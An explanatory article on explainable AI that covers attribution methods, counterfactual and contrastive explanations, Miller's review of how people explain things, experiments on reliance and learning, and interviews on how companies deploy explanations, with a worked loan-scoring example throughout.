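# Whether explanations of AI systems help the people who receive them

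## What explanations of AI systems are, who receives them and what they are for

An explanation of an AI system is information a person receives about why the system produced a particular output or how it works in general. Banks, hospitals and factories now use models that learn their rules from data. A large model can contain millions of interacting numbers, so even its developers cannot follow how it gets from an input to an output. People in the field call such a model a black box. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the effort to make these models understandable. The name is older than the models, and Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, trace it back half a century to the expert systems of that time.

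An explanation's recipient is the person who sees it. "Stakeholder" is broader and covers anyone who wants an explanation, receives one, or has to live with decisions based on the system's output. An engineer may want an explanation in order to find a fault, a doctor to make a better diagnosis, and a rejected loan applicant to get the decision overturned. Experiments are needed to find out whether explanations help with any of these goals, and their results are hard to interpret without some idea of what the recipients saw and what the researchers counted as help.

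### One refused loan, explained three ways

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this formula, where income is in thousands of pounds a year:

score = 0.04 × income − 0.5 × late payments

The bank approves anyone who scores 1 or more. An applicant with an income of 30 and two late payments scores 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2, so the bank refuses the loan. The average applicant, with an income of 40 and half a late payment, scores 1.35.

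One way to explain the refusal is with a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it moved the output. The two best-known methods are SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), and LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). For a formula as simple as the bank's, if the inputs vary independently, the SHAP value of each input is its weight times the difference between this applicant's value and the average. Income gets 0.04 × (30 − 40) = −0.4, and late payments get −0.5 × (2 − 0.5) = −0.75. Together they make −1.15, which is the difference between the output for the average applicant, 1.35, and the output for this one, 0.2.

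A black box has no weights that can be read directly, so SHAP and LIME work from its predictions. SHAP starts from the average prediction, adds the applicant's features one at a time and records how much the expected prediction changes at each step. The order can affect these changes, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs the black box on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original. For an image, the attribution is usually a heatmap, with coloured regions instead of numbers.

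The −0.4 and −0.75 describe the applicant relative to the average applicant, so they change with the reference point. Compared with someone who has an income of 60 and one late payment, the same applicant gets −1.2 for income and −0.5 for late payments. This reverses the order of importance, although the formula and the applicant are the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of this family needs such a reference point. The methods also differ in other hidden choices. The paper cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

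A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in the input for the output to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* for people subject to automated decisions, and their example is also a refused loan. Here the bank could tell the applicant that with no late payments they would have scored 1.2 and been approved. Removing only one late payment would give 0.7, which is too low. An income of 50 with both late payments still on file would also be enough, with a score of exactly 1. More than one counterfactual can therefore be true, and software that searches for the nearest one needs a rule for comparing pounds with missed payments. The bank can produce such a statement without disclosing its formula.

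The third option is an example-based explanation, which consists of similar cases from the data. The bank might show the applicant two earlier refusals, one with an income of 32 and two late payments and the other with an income of 28 and one late payment, and perhaps an approval with an income of 31 and no late payments. Examples contain no weights, so the applicant has to work out which difference counted.

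### One output or the whole model, added afterwards or built in

These explanations all concern a single refusal. An explanation can also cover the whole model. For the bank's formula, one sentence is enough: each late payment counts against an applicant as much as a 12,500-pound drop in income. For a black box, developers often train a small decision tree or rule list to imitate it and show people that instead. The same person may need both kinds of explanation at different times. Liao and Varshney give the example of a doctor who wants an overview of a risk-prediction tool when starting to use it and, later, reasons for a particular patient's prediction. Neither kind substitutes well for the other because, as Ribeiro and colleagues note, a feature that matters a great deal across the model may hardly matter in a particular case.

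A deeper division separates models that people can read directly from black boxes, which need an explanation added afterwards. The bank's formula is readable, and in Lundberg and Lee's words "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". An added explanation is nearly always an approximation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to using such explanations where a person's liberty or health is at stake. If the explanation always matched the black box, it could replace it. Because it doesn't, it is wrong in some cases, and the recipient cannot tell which.

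Rudin's main illustration is a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Suppose it uses age and criminal history but not race. Because both inputs correlate with race in the data, a second model built to imitate the first could reproduce its predictions quite well with a rule about race. Someone reading that rule would wrongly conclude that the first model uses race. Heatmaps have a different weakness. They show which parts of an image a network used, but not how it used them. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog, the map supporting "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map supporting "transverse flute".

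Rudin also disputes that black boxes are needed for accuracy. A list of three rules, using only age and past crimes, predicted rearrest as well as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system that American courts use. Liao and Varshney agree that readable models can often compete with black boxes on well-structured data, but they are more willing to accept approximate explanations. Diagnosing a fault precisely may take a full causal chain, while rough rules may be enough for someone who only wants to predict what the system will do next. Rudin seems to be right about loan files, which have a modest number of meaningful columns. The argument is weaker for images and chatbots, because nobody has a similarly short list of rules that works as well for them.

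### What people want explanations for

The purposes that matter here are five, and each has its typical recipients.

| Purpose | Typical recipients | In the loan case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding faults in the model | Developers, data scientists | Noticing that the model counts some late payments twice |
| Making better decisions | Loan officers, doctors, inspectors | Overruling the score when it misses something important |
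| Contesting a decision, or getting a different one next time | Applicants, patients and others whom the decision affects | Disputing a late payment, or learning what would earn approval |
| Complying with rules | Managers, auditors, regulators | Checking that no forbidden input drives the score |
| Setting trust at the right level | Almost everyone | Knowing which kinds of applicant the score gets wrong |

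Explanations can help people find faults in a model. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model that sorted internet newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME showed that it was relying on words from message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem.

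Explanations have different aims for people who contest a decision. Wachter and colleagues list three: to understand the decision, to have grounds for challenging it, and to know what to change. One explanation may serve some of these aims better than others. The counterfactual about late payments is useful advice for a future application. But if the applicant's complaint is that one of the two late payments never happened, it is more useful to know that correcting the error would raise the score only to 0.7, and the bank would still refuse.

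Compliance differs from the other purposes of explanations because a company can meet the formal requirements without helping anyone understand the system. The EU's data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes how more stakeholders start to ask for explanations that demonstrate legal and ethical conformity once a system leaves development. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) distinguishes explainability, the degree to which a human can understand the reasons for a decision, from the methods that generate explanations. A bank can install such a method and file its output even if applicants understand no more than before.

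*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) criticises earlier schemes for inferring people's needs from their roles, and the table should not be read that way either. In the paper's example of a medical decision tool, physicians want to compare the output with their own clinical expectations and to justify a recommendation to the patient. Patients want some confidence in the recommendation and may have to explain it to their families. Both groups may be well placed to report errors, a task the usual schemes reserve for developers. However, interviews by Umang Bhatt and colleagues found that developers are the main users of explanations in companies.

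### Five things to measure

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computed, so recipients' opinions cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. The warning is especially relevant to language models, which write fluent reasons on request. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still have to assess faithfulness with indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary with the task and the model.

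Felt understanding is the recipient's own report of having understood. It is easy to collect but a poor measure of anything else. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports an experiment in which people's sense of competence did not correlate with how much they had learned.

Trust is an attitude towards the system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, meaning how far people follow the system's advice. The two do not always match, since people may accept advice despite reservations about its source, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out, or because they have no choice. In the 2024 experiment, scores on a questionnaire about closeness to the AI, which included questions about trust, correlated with accuracy (0.26) and almost as strongly with following wrong advice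 (0.22). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 other experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on an AI at the right moments.

Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. A person who agrees with a correct AI may have already held that view, so about half of the studies in the review collect each participant's answer before showing the advice. They then look at whether participants who were wrong switch to correct advice, and whether those who were right keep their answer when the advice is wrong.

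Decision accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct. It was the most common behavioural measure, used in 16 of the 22 studies, and it is what most people would care about, but it does not show how the person reached those decisions.

### A hundred decisions

Suppose an AI gives advice on 100 choices between two options and is right on 80 of them. A person first sees unexplained advice, meaning only the AI's prediction, and then sees the same advice with an explanation.

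| | Unexplained advice | Advice with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 76 | 79 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 14 | 18 |
| Advice followed in total | 90 | 97 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 81 |

With only two options, rejecting wrong advice means choosing correctly, so the score is 76 + 6 = 82 without the explanation and 79 + 2 = 81 with it. With the explanation, the person accepted three more correct recommendations but also four more wrong ones. The person relied on the AI more, and might well report higher trust on a questionnaire, but made slightly worse decisions, so more trust does not by itself show that an explanation helped.

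The total number of answers followed is uninformative because people who follow the AI equally often can differ in accuracy, as *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) explains. Someone who follows this AI 90 times could score as little as 70, by rejecting ten right answers, or as much as 90, by rejecting ten wrong ones. Someone who follows it 97 times can score only between 77 and 83. As people follow the AI more often, their score gets closer to its own score of 80, and they lose the chance to improve on it. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists accepting advice more often than the system is right as one sign of excessive reliance. The person in the example already showed this sign by following the AI 90 times when it was right 80 times.

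The choice of comparison matters as much as the choice of measure. If the person would score 70 without any AI, the score of 82 with advice but no explanation is an example of complementary performance, in which person and AI together do better than either alone. But a researcher who compared only the 70 with the final 81 would report a gain of 11 points from "explainable AI", even though the advice added 12 points and the explanation took one away. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids this mistake by revealing the prediction and its explanation in separate stages.

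The same arithmetic can produce a gain in real data. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from a language model that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised the share of right advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they rejected went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, to roughly 65%, but the researchers caution against concluding that the explanations helped anyone tell good advice from bad. Participants had been rejecting almost a third of the right advice, so a general push towards agreement could raise their accuracy considerably, whereas the person in the table had only four right answers left to gain. Even with explanations, participants would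 have scored about ten points higher by accepting all the AI's advice.

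## Miller's review of how people explain things to each other

The written explanations in the used-car experiment did little to help people tell good advice from bad. Years earlier, Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, had warned that explanations of AI systems would often not help the people who received them, because researchers designed them using their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Hardly anyone in the field was reading the work of philosophers and psychologists, who already knew a good deal about how people explain things to each other.

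Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, described the problem as "inmates running the asylum", a phrase from a book by Alan Cooper, who blamed badly designed software on programmers who design for themselves. To see whether the same was true of explainable AI, they went through the reading list of a 2017 workshop on the subject. They excluded a psychology survey and five off-topic papers, which left 17. Five of these cited research on how people explain things (four according to the paper's text, but its table lists five), and one of the five drew on that research for its method. Fourteen of the 17 had something to test, and four of those tested it on people. One of the four, the paper by Ribeiro and colleagues that introduced LIME, cited no research on how people explain things.

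Miller and colleagues offered their seventeen papers only as an illustration, and so small a sample proves little, but a much larger count supports the same conclusion. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers with keywords about explainability or interpretability, of which 128, or 0.7%, reported some form of human study. A keyword search can miss studies, and some of those papers may contain no claim of helping anyone outside a laboratory, but even if the true share were several times higher, it would still be low.

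In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) reviews more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to fill a gap in AI researchers' reading. The first version appeared online in 2017 and the journal version in 2019. The review covers everyday explanations, meaning answers to why a particular thing happened. Its four main findings are that explanations are contrastive, that people select a few causes out of many, that they prefer causes to statistics, and that explaining is a social exchange.

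### "Why this?" usually means "why this rather than that?"

Miller argues that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than something else they had expected. The philosopher Peter Lipton called the actual event the fact and the expected alternative the foil. People usually leave the foil unstated, but what counts as a good answer depends on it. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well. Lipton's rule is to cite something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the history of the foil.

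In a 2017 experiment, Chin-Parker and Cantelon asked some participants to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a certain category. Participants who gave descriptions listed more features, while those who gave explanations picked out the features that distinguished one category from another. However, the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber don't accept that every why-question implicitly asks why one thing happened rather than another. They think that people who ask out of curiosity may want the whole chain of causes, and that contrastive questions come from surprise.

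To answer such questions, an AI system needs to know the recipient's foil, the alternative they are comparing the outcome with. It can ask the recipient, or its developers can build in a default. Miller suggests comparing a patient whom a model has flagged for glaucoma with typical people who do not have the disease. Once the foil is clear, the explanation is easier to produce because it only has to cover the differences between the two cases.

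A list of feature weights does not do this. Suppose the applicant from the bank example, who has an income of 30 and two late payments, has a sister with the same income and no late payments, and the bank gave her a loan. If the applicant asks why the bank refused them and not her, the answer is the two late payments, since their incomes are the same. The bank's raw weights don't compare the applicant with anyone, and the SHAP values compare the applicant with the average applicant rather than with the sister.

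Contrastive explanations resemble the counterfactual explanations of Wachter and colleagues, and people often confuse them. A counterfactual explanation changes the input, while a contrastive explanation compares two possible outputs, such as two medical treatments, and gives the reasons for choosing one over the other. The difference nearly disappears when there are only two possible outputs, as in the loan case. A European court ruling has accepted explanations by contrast for automated credit decisions. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) holds that counterfactual explanations embody Miller's principles, but argues that in deep neural networks they produce adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that alter the output but mean nothing to a person. The mathematically nearest alternative can be very far from anything the recipient had in mind.

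### Out of many causes, people pick one or two

In 1982 the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky gave people a story about a Mr Jones, who dies on his way home when a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car. The story is a few paragraphs long, but a diagram of it by the psychologist Denis Hilton contains more than 20 events and 30 causes. In one version Jones had taken an unusual route, and in the other he had left work earlier than usual. Kahneman and Tversky asked participants to complete a sentence beginning "if only". Participants tended to imagine that the unusual event in their version had gone differently. When they imagined themselves as relatives of the truck driver, they more often changed something the driver had done.

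Psychologists use the term "mutability" for how easily people can imagine that an event didn't happen. Unusual events are more mutable than normal ones, recent events more than distant ones, and deliberate choices more than accidents. In a story used in a 1991 experiment by Girotto and colleagues, a man gets home too late to save his wife after four events delay him, including abnormal traffic and his own decision to stop at a bar. Participants overwhelmingly chose the stop at the bar as the event to imagine away, wherever it came in the sequence.

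The same preferences shape the explanations people give. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because of faulty seals, but also because there is oxygen in the atmosphere. Every shuttle launches through oxygen and very few have faulty seals, so people mention the seals. A system that imitates this has to pick out one or two causes, which requires some record of what is normal and what the recipient could have done differently.

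SHAP partly meets this demand. In a formula like the bank's, it assigns zero to an input with an average value, as it would to oxygen in a comparison of shuttle launches. But SHAP still produces 200 numbers for a credit model with 200 inputs, and their sizes don't show which inputs the applicant could have controlled.

### People want causes, not statistics

Miller uses an exam example to show why a statistical generalisation makes an unsatisfying explanation. A student asks why they got only 50%, and the teacher replies that most students got about 50%. Adding why most students did badly would help, and telling the student what went wrong in their own paper would help more. Miller summarises the finding as "probabilities probably don't matter", but then qualifies this. Truth and likelihood do matter, but the most likely explanation is not always the one people find best.

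People prefer explanations that are simple, cover a lot and fit what they already believe. The philosopher Paul Thagard built these preferences into a theory of explanatory coherence, and Read and Marcus-Newhall tested it in 1993 with a story about Cheryl, who has gained weight, feels tired and suffers from nausea. Participants preferred a single cause, pregnancy, to a combination of three separate ones. This might simply be good reasoning, since three causes are less likely to occur together than one is to occur alone. To test this, Tania Lombrozo gave participants in a 2007 study figures for how common different diseases were, which in some cases made the combination more likely than the single cause. The preference for the single cause weakened but did not disappear, and participants chose the combination only when it was a good deal more likely.

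An applicant who is given feature weights is in the same position as the student. The bank's model learned from old loans that borrowers with late payments defaulted more often. If the applicant asks why one late payment counts as much as 12,500 pounds of income, the only reason to be found in the model is that these weights fit how other people's loans turned out.

A late payment causes the bank's score to fall, because changing that input changes the score. But an explanation of the model may not be able to show whether late payments cause defaults. Losing a job could cause both, and a model that has learned only correlations cannot distinguish the two possibilities. In the newsgroup example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the word "Posting" pushed the model towards its answer, but using the word does not cause someone to be an atheist. A developer who wants to give people the causal explanations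 they prefer will be tempted to present such a correlation as a cause in the real world.

### Explaining is a conversation

Hilton distinguishes two stages in everyday explanation. Someone first works out why an event happened and then tells somebody else, following the rules of conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice set out these rules in 1975 as maxims: say only what you believe and have evidence for, say as much as the other person needs and no more, be relevant, and be clear.

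Slugoski and colleagues showed in 1993 that people adjust their explanations to what they think the listener already knows. Participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight, and then had to explain the assault to a partner. Some believed that the partner already knew about George's character, and others that the partner knew about the circumstances of the fight. Both groups mentioned what they thought the partner did not know.

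Irrelevant facts can make people give less weight to relevant ones, which psychologists call the dilution effect. Tetlock and Boettger told people that a student called David studied either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict his grades. Adding irrelevant facts about David made the predictions less extreme in both cases. In a follow-up, Tetlock and colleagues told some participants that the facts had been selected at random, and for them the effect disappeared. Apparently, people had assumed the facts were mentioned for a reason. A long list of feature weights risks the same effect, because the small entries make the important ones look less decisive.

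People also expect a particular kind of answer when they ask why somebody did something. According to the psychologist Bertram Malle, they explain intentional actions by reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires of the person who acted, and unintentional ones by causes. Asked why a woman went back into her house, someone might answer that she thinks her key is in there. By saying "thinks", the speaker indicates that he may not agree. People treat objects the same way. In 1944 Heider and Simmel showed participants a film of two triangles and a circle moving about, and the participants described the shapes as having intentions and emotions. Miller therefore expects people to want reasons from machines as well. Such an explanation is possible for a robot whose program contains explicit goals, but the bank's formula has no goals or beliefs to report.

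Miller illustrates the ideal with an imaginary system that labels photographs of insects and spiders. When the user asks why it labelled an animal as a spider instead of a beetle, the system cites the eight legs. Asked how it counted eight, it highlights them in the picture. When the user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, it replies that it only classifies arthropods. To do this, a system needs a record of what it has already told the user and an estimate of what the user knows. Alison Cawsey's EDGE program, which explained complex principles to learners in the early 1990s, already kept such a record, although only a few people tried it. Liao and Varshney also conclude from the review that the exchange should continue until the person understands enough to act. A table of weights is the same for every reader and doesn't let them ask a follow-up question.

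### Finding the causes is not the same as explaining them

Miller therefore distinguishes causal attribution from explanation. Extracting the causes of an output and displaying them is causal attribution. Explanation also requires selecting the causes that answer a particular person's question. By this standard, SHAP, LIME and heatmaps provide material for explanations, but most of the explaining remains to be done.

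Miller considers attribution the easiest part of explaining a decision in many cases, because the causes of an AI system's decision are well understood and accessible in the model. This is true of a planning program or a short formula, but not of a black box. Sarpong and Commey point out that different attribution methods can disagree about the same black-box prediction. Selecting the top two causes from one method's list would make the explanation shorter and easier to follow, but no more likely to be correct.

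Some recipients also need more complete explanations. In a 2013 study that Miller reports, Kulesza and colleagues gave people explanations of song recommendations that varied in correctness and completeness. Participants understood the recommender best when the explanations were both correct and complete, and completeness mattered more. Those explanations took more effort to read, which is a real drawback for someone choosing a song. A data scientist looking for a fault will usually accept the extra effort, because the fault may lie in a cause that an ordinary listener would skip.

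An explanation that selects only some causes can mislead even if everything it says is true. Suppose another applicant to the same bank has an income of 20 and two late payments, which gives a score of 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2. The bank tells this person that the late payments led to the refusal. This is a good choice by Miller's criteria, because the late payments were deliberate or at least controllable, were unusual, and did lower the score. But without them the score would be 0.8, which is still too low, so the applicant could spend a year paying every bill on time and be refused again. The full list of causes, including income, would have been more useful, though less satisfying. A company also considers its own reputation when choosing what to mention, and Liao and Varshney point designers to research on impression management, which studies how people influence others' views of them by controlling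 information.

Miller's review suggests that if an explanation is meant to create trust, persuading the recipient could sometimes matter more than giving the true cause. A less likely but more convincing explanation might then be better if it gets people to act in a positive way. This is hard to reconcile with appropriate reliance, since a persuasive explanation also persuades people to accept wrong advice.

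*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), which takes its guidelines for useful explanations from Miller, cites Ellen Langer's work on "placebic" information, which has the form of a reason but no content. In that work, people noticed when an explanation was missing, but could be content with an empty one when little was at stake. An example of an empty explanation would be "We refused your application because it did not meet our lending criteria." A satisfaction questionnaire may not distinguish it from an informative one.

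### Contrastive explanations tested on people

The review contains few tests of its recommendations on people who use AI systems. Other researchers have since run such tests, mostly testing the claim that explanations should be contrastive, and the results depend a good deal on what they measured.

Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, surveyed 698 people in the United States in 2022 about which explanations they preferred. Each person read one of six stories about an AI decision, such as a refused loan, a diagnosis or a late arrival predicted by a driving app, and ranked six explanations of it. One gave all the reasons. Three were contrastive and compared the person with someone who had the opposite outcome, with their own past, or with a hypothetical version of themselves. Two described similar cases. Contrary to what Miller's argument predicts, the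 complete explanation came first overall on every measure, including how understandable and how trustworthy it seemed.

The refused loan was an exception. Participants most liked the explanation of what would have earned approval and the comparison with a successful applicant. In the story about a late arrival, a comparison with an ordinary day did about as well as the complete explanation. Contrasts seem to appeal most when people have an obvious alternative in mind, as they do when they have just been refused a loan. The ranking may also have favoured complete explanations, because participants, unlike a real applicant, saw all six and could notice what the short ones left out.

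Some of the comments support Thagard's point about coherence. In 135 cases, participants justified their ranking by whether the explanation mentioned factors they considered important or unnecessary. One participant who read about the loan wrote, "Income matters". People who judge this way will rank an explanation higher for agreeing with them, whether or not the model used income.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, looked at trust. BDI agents are programs that choose actions based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, so they can give the kind of reasons Malle describes. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague, Ann, is not in her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. Only two parts are needed to explain why it fetched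 its own card instead of a colleague's: it has a card, and it prefers using its own. The software finds these two by discarding every reason that applies equally to the fact and the foil.

In the experiment, 104 people read about a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with contrastive explanations, full explanations or none. Median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone with contrastive explanations, 3.33 and 3.5 with no explanation, and between 3 and 3.2 for both with full explanations. The differences between contrastive explanations and none were small enough to be due to chance. In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read no explanation.

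A contrastive explanation can also fail if it uses the wrong foil. In one scenario, the software explained why the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. The filter had removed the information that the pancake was ready to turn, and participants preferred the full explanation. Winikoff suspects that they had never thought of tossing it, and recommends letting users specify the foil.

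People who supervise automated ships also liked contrastive explanations in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), which tested such explanations for a collision-avoidance system. Participants' comments suggested that explanations would be most useful on request, in complicated situations with several ships. The researchers warn that some of the enthusiasm may come from an effect that usually fades.

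None of these studies measured whether anyone made better decisions. Zana Buçinca and colleagues measured this in a 2025 conference paper, *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. To predict the foil, the wrong choice a person would most likely make, they trained a model to imitate exercise recommendations collected from laypeople. For each new case, the software compared the AI's recommendation with the foil, kept only the aspects on which the two differed, and used a language model to turn these into prose.

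In one case, the AI recommended pilates to Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. A one-sided explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, including its low intensity and its indoor group setting. The contrastive explanation compared pilates with resistance training, which many people would choose. Its reasoning was that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

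Each of the 628 participants chose among seven exercises in 24 cases: the first five without help, the next 14 with whatever help their group received, and the last five without help, to measure how much they had learned. The AI was right in about 71% of cases, while people on their own were right in about 30%.

| Help in the middle 14 cases | Correct afterwards, without help | Wrong advice followed |
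| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32% | – |
| Advice with one-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Advice contrasted with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Advice contrasted with the participant's own choice | 43% | 59% |
| Advice contrasted with the predicted choice | 47% | 58% |

Participants who saw the predicted contrast outperformed those who saw one-sided explanations by eight percentage points in learning, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. This is the best evidence so far for Miller's claim that an explanation should address the gap between what happened and what the person expected. The evidence that the foil has to be a likely one is weaker. The predicted contrast beat the random one by six points, which could be chance, perhaps because, as Buçinca and colleagues note, even a random exercise was a fairly sensible suggestion. Using the participant's actual choice did no better than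 using the prediction, though it should have worked best. People in that group also felt less competent and less free, probably because the AI kept correcting them.

The learning test came straight after the task, so the experiment doesn't show how long the gain lasts. The gain was larger for people who, according to a questionnaire, actively consider other points of view. They got 52% of their later answers right, compared with 42% for the rest. No group saw advice without an explanation, so the experiment shows that one kind of explanation taught people more than another, but not how much they would have learned from the recommendation alone.

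While the AI was helping, the contrast made no difference to the quality of people's decisions. Accuracy was 56% with the predicted contrast and 58% with one-sided explanations, and both groups followed wrong advice equally often. One reason is that when the AI recommended the wrong exercise, the software contrasted it with another wrong exercise that people were less likely to choose. Neither option on the screen was correct, and the text still supported the AI's choice. Miller has since proposed showing people evidence for and against the options instead of a recommendation.

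## Bhatt and colleagues' interviews on who receives explanations in practice

Outside these experiments, companies have to decide whether to produce explanations and who should see them. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about fifty people from about thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, which they believed to be the first study of the question. They found that explanations mostly went to engineers, who used them to check their own models, and rarely to the people affected by a model's decisions.

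The study had two groups of interviewees. Fiddler Labs, which sells software for monitoring and explaining models, led about twenty hour-long interviews with data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanations. The second group was about thirty people from about twenty organisations, who answered questions about what explanations their organisations used, for whom and why. About half of this group were research scientists or engineers, a third were executives, and the rest were professors who had advised companies.

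The data scientists in the first group mostly wanted help with their own work. They struggled to work out why a model did badly on certain inputs and which features they could drop. One had 60 features and suspected that five would be enough. They also worried about drift, a change in the incoming data after a model goes into use, and wanted to know whether the drifting features were important to the model's output. In banks, internal risk and legal teams have to review every model, and the data scientists hoped explanations would help them show that a small change in the input didn't cause a large change in the output. Some also wanted explanations for customers, including one company that needed to give people reasons for its underwriting decisions and another that needed to answer complaints.

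### Eight deployments and their recipients

Bhatt and colleagues list eight selected cases from the second group, in which organisations had already used explanations. The table below sorts them by recipient.

| Recipients | What the model does | Explanation | How the organisation compared methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loan officers | Predicts loan repayment | Feature attribution | Completeness |
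| Risk analysts | Assesses insurance risks | Feature attribution | Completeness |
| Content moderators | Flags malicious reviews | Feature attribution | Completeness |
| Engineers | Distributes cash | Feature attribution | Sensitivity |
| Engineers | Detects smiles | Feature attribution | Faithfulness |
| Engineers | Deals with applications for Medicare, the American public health insurance | Counterfactual explanation | Size of the change |
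| Quality-assurance engineers | Judges whether a post is positive or negative | Feature attribution | Size of the change |
| Quality-assurance engineers | Detects objects in images | Smallest change that fools the model | Size of the change |

Engineers received the explanations in five of the eight cases, and people who use the model's output in their work received them in the other three. None of the recipients were borrowers, patients or policyholders.

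The last two cases are explanations only in a loose sense. The quality-assurance engineers wanted to know how much someone would have to alter an image or a post before the model misclassified it. For images, they saw the average size of this change across a set of test images. That number measures how hard the filter is to fool, but it doesn't explain any particular decision. Without these two cases, the table splits evenly between engineers and other staff. The table is therefore better evidence that affected people were left out than that engineers dominated. For the second claim, Bhatt and colleagues rely on the interviews as a whole.

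Completeness, in the last column, means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the reference output, as they did for the refused loan applicant. Sensitivity is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An engineer can calculate both without talking to a recipient. No organisation in the eight cases compared explanations by whether loan officers, analysts or moderators made better decisions with them.

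### A credit-risk firm that used Shapley values

Organisation A, as the study calls it, explains credit models for financial institutions. An institution's data scientists first train a model to the accuracy they want. Risk analysts then stress-test it, and loan officers and other decision-makers check its outputs and decide whether to override them. Organisation A produces approximate Shapley values, the kind of attribution that SHAP calculates. Before launch, the risk analysts use these to check that the model relies on the same features as a human would.

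Organisation A had also tried LIME, but found that its explanations did not fit human intuition. This may reflect a known weakness of LIME, which draws its altered copies of a case at random, so the explanation can vary with the copies it draws. But an explanation can also be unintuitive because the model is doing something strange, which a risk analyst needs to know. An organisation that picks the method with the most intuitive results may be selecting for plausibility over faithfulness.

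Customer support staff at the institutions could use the Shapley values to tell people what had gone into a loan decision. The staff saw each feature's share of the total as a percentage, so age, for instance, might account for 55% of a decision. Organisation A did not yet show explanations directly to applicants, but hoped to do so eventually.

Percentages of this kind don't show applicants how close they came to approval. For the refused applicant with an income of 30 and two late payments, the bank's formula gives 35% for income and 65% for late payments. Another applicant, with an income of 36.7 and one late payment, gets the same percentages. But the first scored 0.2 and the second 0.97, and approval requires a score of 1. The second applicant could probably succeed next year with a small pay rise, while the first is still far from approval.

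### A driver-monitoring firm that couldn't add up its heatmaps

Organisation B builds models that read drivers' facial expressions from video. Its engineers used heatmaps to check whether a smile detector was relying on the mouth. This worked well on very small datasets, where the engineers could see in which situations the model detected smiles that weren't there and whether its correct answers were based on the right part of the picture.

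The difficulty was that the company had 100 million frames, and no one can look at that many heatmaps. An analyst can average the attributions for income over thousands of loan applicants, because income means the same thing for each of them. But a pixel that shows a mouth in one frame may show a cheek or a window in the next, so the average of many heatmaps is a blur. The firm's vice president of AI thought that aggregated heatmaps contained little information. Organisation B considered clustering the frames by what the model was focusing on, but people would still have had to label the clusters by hand.

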